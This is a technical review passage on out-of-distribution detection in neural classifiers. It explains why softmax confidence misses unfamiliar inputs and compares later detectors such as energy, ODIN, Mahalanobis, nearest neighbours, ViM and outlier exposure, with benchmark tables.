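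One test of confident outliers used the "Striped" class from Textures, a dataset of surface patterns. ImageNet has no general class for stripes, but the scores on striped images were indistinguishable from those on familiar images, so detection was close to chance. The result was the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for all four scores tested: the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest logit, entropy, and the energy score (another function of the logits).

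A broader comparison covered 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet, the MSP wrongly accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the other three scores averaged over 60%. The average hides large differences between models, as these FPR95 values for the MSP show:

| Model | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small convolutional network) | 83.2% | 71.0% |
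| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ViT-S/16 (small vision transformer) | 79.7% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (large convolutional network) | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 (very large, pretrained on internet-scale data) | 56.2% | 48.0% |

Even the best model in the table accepts about half of the unfamiliar images. The MSP is still somewhat informative at an FPR95 of 66.5%, because a score with no information would accept 95% of them.

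### A text classifier at chance level

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on sentence pairs from the Multi-NLI dataset to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. With pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, as the unfamiliar inputs, the four scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no better than random scoring.

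The second test used QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The paper's main text gives an FPR95 above 92% for this test too, but the paper's table lists values from 82.6% to 88.4%.

SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its captions represent a covariate shift, and the model may well label most of them correctly. If it does, failing to flag them matters mainly when the aim is to detect a change of source, as with the noisy speech in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments.

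### Do Bayesian methods and ensembles help?

One possible remedy is to average the predicted probabilities of many classifiers. An ensemble does this with several separately trained networks. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a distribution over plausible values and averages the predictions over that distribution. Both methods are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to know which model is right. The other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity in the data themselves, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

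Suppose two networks classify an airplane. If one gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%, averaging their outputs lowers the MSP to 50%. Their disagreement exposes an unfamiliar input that either network alone would have accepted. But if both give "cat" 99%, the average is also 99%, and the ensemble misses the airplane.

Li and colleagues do not expect Bayesian methods and ensembles to solve this problem. They conclude that these methods get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as in-distribution data grow. More data narrows the range of plausible models, and with unlimited data only one remains. Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, then vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer on the features of a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its detection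 got worse and approached that of an ordinary last layer.

There is theoretical work on the other side. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two classes that a normal distribution over the weights keeps confidence below a fixed limit, however far away the input is. A distribution over the last layer alone is enough. Applied to the two-class example, with a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of s on that slope, their approximation gives

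log-odds ≈ 2x / √(1 + (π/8)s²x²).

The numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to x, so the ratio levels off. With s = 1, confidence is 95.9% at x = 10 and never exceeds 96.1%, however large x gets. With 100 times as much data, s falls to about 0.1, and confidence at x = 10 returns to 99.999996%. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that the benefit fades as data accumulate.

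The formula also shows that limiting confidence doesn't necessarily improve detection. The score still rises with distance from zero, so x = 10 still ranks above nearly every familiar input, and the AUROC doesn't change. In a network with many features, s can be larger in directions the training data never covered, which can improve the ranking.

In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), the same researchers acknowledge that such networks can remain overconfident far from the training data, because the variance of the output grows only with the square of the distance. They add an infinite set of extra features that makes the variance grow with the cube, so the denominator in the formula above eventually outgrows the numerator and confidence falls to an even split. This would catch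 the input in the two-class example if it were far enough out, but not a dog whose features coincide with those of a cat, since that input isn't far from the training data.

Experiments give a more mixed picture than either argument. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared the entropy of an ordinary network's probabilities with the entropy of probabilities averaged over 500 samples from a Bayesian network. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets:

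| Training images | Ordinary network | Bayesian network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 46.8% | 85.8% | 39.0 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 73.3% | 91.8% | 18.5 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 90.5% | 91.2% | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues' claim that more data harms Bayesian detectors is too general. The Bayesian advantage on MNIST shrank with more data, as they would predict, but the Bayesian network itself got better at detection. One likely reason is that Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, so more data also improved the features, while Li and colleagues kept the features fixed and changed only the last layer.

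The large gains on MNIST also warrant caution, because with 500 images the Bayesian network was the more accurate classifier (92.6% against 84.2%). On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the advantage nearly disappeared.

The CIFAR-10 experiment also included a score that isolates epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy of the individual samples from the entropy of their average. Its mean AUROC was only 68.7%, though it should have done best if epistemic uncertainty were the right signal.

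### Do larger models solve it?

Larger models with broader pretraining miss fewer unfamiliar inputs, as the FPR95 table shows. To find out how much of the remaining error any detector could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and the unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from both groups. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance.

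This comparison covered twelve models. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC even with features from the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but that is strictly true only for linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

The best practical detector did worse than the oracle on every model, so it left much of the available information unused. Detectors that measure distance between features did so mostly because of irrelevant features, which add distance without helping to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. On four ImageNet models, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required the unfamiliar images, and directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made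 detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

In a separate comparison of 54 models, the AUROC of the MSP rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already been trained on the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

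This is encouraging for a designer who can pretrain on nearly everything the system will encounter, but it is less informative about inputs that nobody anticipated.

### Adding information about the unfamiliar

The classifier has no output for "none of these", so an obvious fix is to add one. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

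Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give low confidence to a chosen set of unfamiliar images. In tests, it improved the detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look nothing like the photographs in that set. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy pictures of familiar objects, because the classifier had learned to give low confidence to some images it should have recognised.

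Combining two scores did not reliably help either. The sum of the MSP and a feature-distance score did better than either score alone on Textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

The two-class example suggests one more remedy, which is to estimate p(x) and reject inputs where it is low. This would catch x = 10. But an input can be unfamiliar without being improbable, because what matters is how likely it is under the alternative source compared with the training distribution:

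p(OOD|x) ∝ p(x|OOD) / p(x).

Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives lower density to values farther from 0 in either direction, and detects the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 85.5%. A terrible model, with its mean far below 0, gives lower density to higher values and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie on the positive side.

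Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real features. As they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where it could often reconstruct patterns it had never trained on.

### How much do the misses matter?

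Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as the MSP still tend to match the best results, even on more sophisticated benchmarks, and that broad pretraining generally improves detection. They argue that this success depends on which inputs a detector receives, and that better formulas won't change this. The experiments strongly support the dependence on inputs. Better formulas can't help when unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones, but the gap between practical detectors and the oracle leaves room for better use of the features.

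Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to them directly and describes his findings as complementary. When he audited a detector on scanned documents, it scored an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, because of a mistake in the test. The model had been trained on office memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After he removed the memos from training and refitted the models, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

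Some apparent failures are therefore errors in the benchmark, but the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the correction. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% using the detector's signals, and no detector fitted only to familiar data came close to matching it. Balachandran studied detectors based on internal features, not the MSP, so this result supports the general argument but isn't further evidence about softmax confidence.

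Other researchers question whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is the right goal. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it discards incorrect predictions, whatever their origin. By that standard, accepting x = 10 is a mistake only if the input comes from a third class. If it is a rare member of class B, the label is correct and there is no benefit in rejecting it. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, another position paper, argues against treating these detectors mainly as a way to find new classes.

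Li and colleagues partly agree, since they also want models to handle blurred photographs or images from another hospital, not just flag them. But an airplane labelled "cat" is both unfamiliar and misclassified, so missing it is an error under either standard. To catch it, a detector needs information that the MSP leaves out, either from elsewhere in the network or from examples of inputs the classifier was never meant to recognise.

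## How do later detectors try to improve on it?

Later detectors each try to recover some of the information that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) leaves out. The softmax keeps only the differences between the logits, the last layer keeps only part of the hidden features, and ordinary training gives the network no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The detectors that need the least computation use the logits directly. Others measure how the score changes when the image is altered slightly, compare hidden features with those of the training data, or retrain the classifier on examples of inputs it should reject.

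Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2023. Researchers originally tested them on the networks of the time, mostly with far-OOD images. Those results explain why each idea caught on, but they don't show how the methods would rank today.

### What the softmax cancels out

Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

log MSP = z_max − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)),

where z_max is the largest logit. The second term is called the log-sum-exp. It is a smoothed version of the largest logit, and exceeds it by at most log n.

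The log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Adding 10 to every logit raises both terms by 10, so the MSP stays the same. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, and logits of 14, 11 and 10 give 14 − 14.066 = −0.066. The MSP is 93.6% in both cases.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) explain why the maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses unfamiliar inputs. The log of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of that signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an MSP of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, while the log-sum-exps were much further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

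This fits the familiarity hypothesis, because missing features can lower all the logits together.

### Maximum logit

The simplest way to keep the level of the logits is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit, z_max, as the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may give a familiar object a low MSP because it divides the probability among similar classes.

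In a classifier whose classes are three dog breeds, a truck and a ship, a clear photograph of a husky might produce logits of 12, 11.5 and 11 for the breeds and 0 for the vehicles, which gives an MSP of 51%. An unfamiliar animal might produce 4, 1 and 1 for the breeds and 0 for the vehicles, which gives 88%. A detector using the MSP would therefore rate the unfamiliar animal as more likely than the husky to belong to a known class, while one using the maximum logit would rate the husky higher, by 12 to 4.

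The maximum logit costs nothing extra and has no settings to tune. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are more distinct, it made almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08% for the MSP. The gain was much larger for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Its average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, and its average FPR95 fell from 53.0% to 36.6%:

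| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10% | 6% |
| Random black-or-white pixel values | 20% | 10% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 59% | 6% |
| Textures | 86% | 72% |
| Other kinds of scene | 88% | 89% |

About two thirds of the average improvement came from the blobs. The FPR95 did not improve on scenes from new classes, the most realistic of these tests. On ImageNet, the gains were smaller for real photographs. The FPR95 fell from 68% to 56% on textures and from 64% to 59% on Places365.

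The maximum logit has a clearer advantage when an image can have several correct labels. If a photograph shows a cat on a sofa and both logits are 8, the softmax gives each class at most 50%, although neither label is in doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying a softmax to a multi-label classifier lowered the AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90.3%.

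Some later detectors use more than the largest logit. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, combine the largest logit with some of the next largest, chosen separately for each model. They report an FPR95 on ImageNet 6.73% lower than with the maximum logit alone. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), in models that match images with class names, a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the maximum logit because it uses all the logits.

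### The energy score

Liu and colleagues keep the other term of the identity, the log-sum-exp. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)),

where T is a temperature. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector accepts an input when −E is above the threshold. With T = 1, −E is the log-sum-exp. The name comes from physics, where a low-energy state is a probable one.

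The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by only −log MSP, which is 0.07 when the MSP is 93.6% and 0.69 when it is 50%. The energy score therefore gives a slightly higher value to an input that several classes fit well.

Liu and colleagues compared it with the MSP on a Wide ResNet, a broad convolutional network, and averaged the results over six unfamiliar datasets:

| Trained on | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
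|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by 18 points but AUROC rose by only one point, so the improvement was largely confined to strict thresholds. AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, Textures and SVHN. Raising the temperature made detection worse, so Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, which leaves no parameter to tune.

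They also argue that energy follows p(x), the density of the inputs, while the MSP does not. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy will follow the density, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. For example, the loss is the same for logits of 4, 1 and 0 as for 14, 11 and 10.

In the example of two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, logits of −x and x give the correct class probabilities. So do −(x + 1)²/2 and −(x − 1)²/2, because at any given x both logits are lower by the same amount. A classifier could therefore learn either pair with the same training loss. With the first pair, the log-sum-exp is 0.69 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 10, so the energy detector accepts the outlier at x = 10. With the second pair, it is 0.19 at x = 0 and −40.5 at x = 10, so the detector easily rejects the outlier.

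Liu and colleagues' argument rests on the direction in which training pushes the logits. Each step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. If a step acts directly on the logits, it changes the log-sum-exp in proportion to

p_y − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This is never negative when the classifier's prediction is correct, so training does tend to lower the energy of familiar images. But it says nothing directly about the energy of images outside the training data, and the case for the score there is empirical.

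### Generalized entropy

Generalized entropy (GEN) goes back to the softmax probabilities and uses them differently. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted a score that works with any trained softmax classifier and needs neither its training data nor examples of outliers. The formula is

GEN = p₁^γ(1 − p₁)^γ + p₂^γ(1 − p₂)^γ + … + p_M^γ(1 − p_M)^γ,

where the sum covers the M largest probabilities and γ is between 0 and 1. A higher value means more uncertainty. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a documentation page for a software library, gives γ = 0.1 as the authors' proposal.

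A small γ magnifies differences among small probabilities. If the predicted probabilities change from 0.98, 0.02 and 0 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the MSP stays the same and ordinary entropy rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, but GEN with γ = 0.1 rises from 1.35 to 1.94. If familiar images usually leave one plausible alternative while unfamiliar ones leave several, their GEN scores will differ even when the top probability is high.

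The same sensitivity is why the sum is limited to M classes. If 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each had a probability of one in a million, they would add about 226 to the sum, while no single class can add more than 0.87. The score would then mostly measure noise in the smallest probabilities.

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on ImageNet classifiers, and the supplement to *GEN* lists six architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Like the MSP, GEN has no access to the overall level of the logits, as these scores for the two sets of logits show:

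| Score | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 14, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GEN (γ = 0.1, all classes) | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 14 |
| Log-sum-exp (negative energy) | 4.07 | 14.07 |

### ODIN

ODIN keeps the MSP but changes both the softmax and the image before computing it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe a procedure with four steps:

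1. Run the image through the classifier, divide the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and compute the MSP.
2. Compute the gradient of log MSP with respect to every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the score.
3. Move each pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score.
4. Run the altered image through the classifier, compute its MSP at the same temperature, and compare this with the threshold.

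In symbols, the altered image is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log MSP(x; T)).

The classifier still labels the original image, so its accuracy doesn't change. Detection requires one backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass for the altered image.

The high temperature makes the MSP depend mostly on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which Liang and colleagues found was usually larger for familiar images. At T = 1,000 the scores are very close together, but a threshold can still separate them. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 0.33411, and logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.33350.

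The high temperature also reduces an effect that lowers the scores of familiar images. A familiar dog photograph may have a high logit for "cat" and very low ones for "truck" and "ship", so the gaps between the top logit and the others vary widely. For a given average gap, wide variation lowers the MSP. This effect shrinks as T grows, and raising T beyond about 100 helps little.

Altering the pixels helps because it tends to raise the score of a familiar image more than that of an unfamiliar image with the same MSP. To a first approximation, it raises log MSP by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which tend to be larger for the familiar image. If ε is too large, the approximation is no longer accurate and detection gets worse.

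These are some of the original FPR95 results for a DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet crops | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet crops | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

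The result in the first row made ODIN well known. The crops are random patches of larger photographs and often show only part of an object or a background, which makes them statistically unlike CIFAR images. ODIN helped much less with new objects photographed in the same style. Its benefit also depended on the network. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 for the same crops fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

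### Was ODIN tuned on the test?

For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, then tested ODIN on the rest. ODIN's settings therefore suited the kind of image it had to detect, while the MSP had no settings to adjust. A designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tune a detector this way. In their work on the maximum logit, Hendrycks and colleagues call such evaluations more lenient than their own.

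Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning data appears not to matter. In an appendix, they tuned ODIN on one dataset and tested it on the others. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets, including two that contained only random noise, gave the same FPR95 of 4.3% on TinyImageNet crops.

The exception was LSUN crops, patches of scene photographs for which the best ε was zero. Tuning on them roughly doubled the FPR95 on three other datasets, from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized TinyImageNet images, from 4.8% to 10.4% on resized LSUN images, and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN, another set of scenes. ODIN's FPR95 was still much lower than the MSP's, which was between 33.6% and 40.7% on these datasets.

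The reply is therefore convincing for the kinds of image tested, but all seven datasets contained noise or unrelated photographs. When the unfamiliar images came from 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100, the best settings for the DenseNet were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which make ODIN almost the same as plain MSP. Settings chosen on far OOD images may not suit near ones, or even every far dataset. In the experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, ODIN missed about half the house numbers in SVHN.

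### Mahalanobis distance

The methods above depend on the logits, so they work poorly when an unfamiliar image gets logits like those of a familiar one. Other detectors measure how far an image's hidden features are from those of the training data.

Kimin Lee and colleagues did this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They treat the features of each class as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score for an input with features f is

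M(x) = −min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The covariance matrix describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together, so a deviation makes the distance large only if it is unusual. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a variance of 100. A deviation of 3 from the mean on the first feature gives a squared distance of 9, while a deviation of 10 on the second gives only 1.

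The full method repeats this at several layers of the network. At each layer, it finds the closest class, alters the image slightly to bring it closer to that class, and recomputes the distance. The alteration resembles ODIN's change to the pixels. A logistic regression then combines the distances from the layers into one score.

The class means and covariance require labelled training data only once. Altering the image requires a backward pass for each layer. The logistic regression is harder to justify in practice because it must learn its weights from examples of both familiar and abnormal inputs. Liu and colleagues contrast this requirement with the energy score, which needs no extra data.

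*E-ADDA* (2022) quotes an original comparison in which detection accuracy was 85.06% for the MSP, 91.08% for ODIN and 95.75% for the Mahalanobis distance. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a Wide ResNet, replacing the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance lowered the average FPR95 from 80.4% to 54.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 51.0% to 37.1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the energy score did better than the Mahalanobis distance by FPR95 but worse by AUROC.

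### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean, which may not be true of real classes. If half the cat images have a feature value near −3 and the other half near 3, the class mean is 0, where there are no cat images. An unfamiliar image with a feature value of 0 would get the best possible score.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), by Sun and colleagues, drops this assumption. The detector scales every feature vector to length 1, finds the k-th closest training image to the new input, and uses the negative distance as the score:

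S(x) = −|z − z₍ₖ₎|,

where z is the scaled feature vector of the input and z₍ₖ₎ is that of its k-th nearest neighbour. In the example above, and leaving out the scaling, the unfamiliar image is about 3 away from the closest cats, so the detector can reject it. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.

The method needs no class labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the detector has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new image. Storing a ResNet-50's 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Keeping the features of only a sample of the training images reduces both storage and search time.

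The coinciding and irrelevant features that Li and colleagues describe weaken both distance scores. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 also removes useful information, because unfamiliar images often have shorter vectors.

### ViM: adding a class for the leftovers

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. The features of training images usually vary much more in some directions than in others. ViM finds these main directions and computes a residual, the part of an input's features that lies outside them. An image similar to the training data should have a small residual.

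The detector turns the length of the residual into an extra logit, v = α|r|, and appends it to the classifier's own logits. The constant α makes the average extra logit on training images equal to their average largest logit, which puts both on the same scale. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

p(extra) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

If the classifier's logits are 4, 1 and 0, an extra logit of 2 has a softmax probability of 11%, and an extra logit of 6 has 87%. Raising the classifier's logits by 10, to 14, 11 and 10, reduces the probability for an extra logit of 6 to 0.03%. The overall level of the logits now matters because the extra logit doesn't rise with them. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by the extra logit plus the energy.

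ViM adds the "none of these" output that an ordinary softmax lacks, without retraining or examples of unfamiliar inputs. It requires one calculation on the training features and one extra projection for each image. The residual is informative only when an unfamiliar image has features in unusual directions, so ViM still misses inputs that use familiar features in familiar combinations.

### Outlier exposure

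The remaining source of information is a set of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier to be unsure about images from outside its classes. The training loss is

L = average of −log p_y(x) over familiar images + λ × average of H(U, p(x′)) over outliers.

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss for the correct class y. In the second, U is an even split over the classes, and H is the cross-entropy between that split and the classifier's probabilities:

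H(U, p) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" trains the classifier on outliers as well, adding a term λH to the loss, where H is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the softmax output for an outlier. If an outlier has logits of 4, 1 and 0, H is 2.40. H falls to its minimum, log 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three classes have equal probability, so training pushes the logits of outliers together. The paper uses a weight λ of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, chosen so that classification accuracy would hardly change.

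The detector is still the MSP and only the classifier is different, so detection takes no longer than before. The extra work is in collecting outliers and training on them, although ten more passes through the data were enough for the image classifiers.

For CIFAR and SVHN, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after the removal of any that also appear in CIFAR. Other classifiers used photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet categories, without the 1,000 standard ones. The test datasets were different again, and each result averages over several of them. FPR95 here treats unfamiliar images as the positive class, so it measures false alarms on familiar ones:

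| Trained on | FPR95, before | FPR95, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Using Wikipedia sentences as outliers improved text classifiers too, raising the AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts and from 61.6% to 89.3% for movie reviews.

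The gains from outlier exposure are much larger than those from changing the formula for the score, which suggests that the baseline was limited mainly by what the network had learned. The comparison with the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) is uneven, though, because outlier exposure uses a huge amount of additional data.

### Which outliers?

Outlier exposure is useful only if what the classifier learns carries over to other unfamiliar inputs. In one case, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

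But the outliers have to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. In earlier research, images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the boundaries between classes had worked better. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a large and diverse collection of real images was enough, without selecting ones close to the training data.

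A collection that broad probably contains pictures resembling many of the test images, even if no image appears in both. The results may therefore be less encouraging for inputs unlike anything in the collection, such as the digits in Li and colleagues' tests.

A raw collection can have the opposite problem and include familiar objects. If cat photographs end up among the outliers, training teaches a cat-and-dog classifier to be unsure about cats. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies two thresholds to each unlabelled image's energy during training, sorting the images into three groups. The method adds the images it selects as familiar to the classification loss and those it selects as unfamiliar to the outlier exposure loss.

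Liu and colleagues train with outliers using the energy score instead of the MSP. Their loss penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, which creates a gap between the two groups. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, it was 47.6%, compared with 58.1%. The loss also sets the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not, but the designer has to choose the two limits.

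### Softmax-based methods in 2026

New methods continue to build on softmax confidence. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question the target used in outlier exposure, which splits probability evenly across the classes. They give the example of a school bus shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. An even split implies that the bus is equally close to all three classes, although it has more in common with a truck.

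This method softens the classifier's prediction for an outlier with a temperature, which it adjusts during training, and uses the result as a target. For example, if the outlier is a bus with logits of 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck, a temperature of 4 produces a target of 21% cat, 21% dog and 58% truck. One part of the loss moves this target towards an even split between the classes, and another moves the classifier's prediction towards the target. The temperature is used only during training.

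This target allows the bus a higher MSP, but Wan and colleagues argue that pushing every outlier to an even split reduces the achievable separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their theorem gives an upper bound on that separation, and a higher bound doesn't guarantee a better detector, so the experiments are stronger evidence. They report FPR95 values lower than outlier exposure's by 0.64% to 2.40% on near OOD images and by 2.10% to 9.11% on far ones, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet.

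*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) changes the training loss and uses no outliers. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and scored with the MSP, the average AUROC against SVHN rose from 88.2% with ordinary cross-entropy to 94.3%. Against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset, it rose only from 86.1% to 87.0%.

The same experiment shows how much the MSP's performance can vary between training runs. Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy from different random starting points had AUROCs on SVHN with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Some were highly confident about house numbers and others were not. If a new detector beats the MSP by two or three points on a single network, the difference may be due to that particular network.

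*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* leaves the classifier unchanged and measures the curvature of the log-sum-exp, which is how quickly its slope changes when the hidden features change. Before any adjustment for the length of the feature vector, the total curvature is

p₁|w₁|² + … + pₙ|wₙ|² − |p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ|²,

where w₁ to wₙ are the weight vectors of the classes. This measures how spread out the plausible classes are. It is near zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and larger when the probability is divided between classes with very different weights. Doubt between two breeds of dog therefore counts for less than doubt between a dog and a truck.

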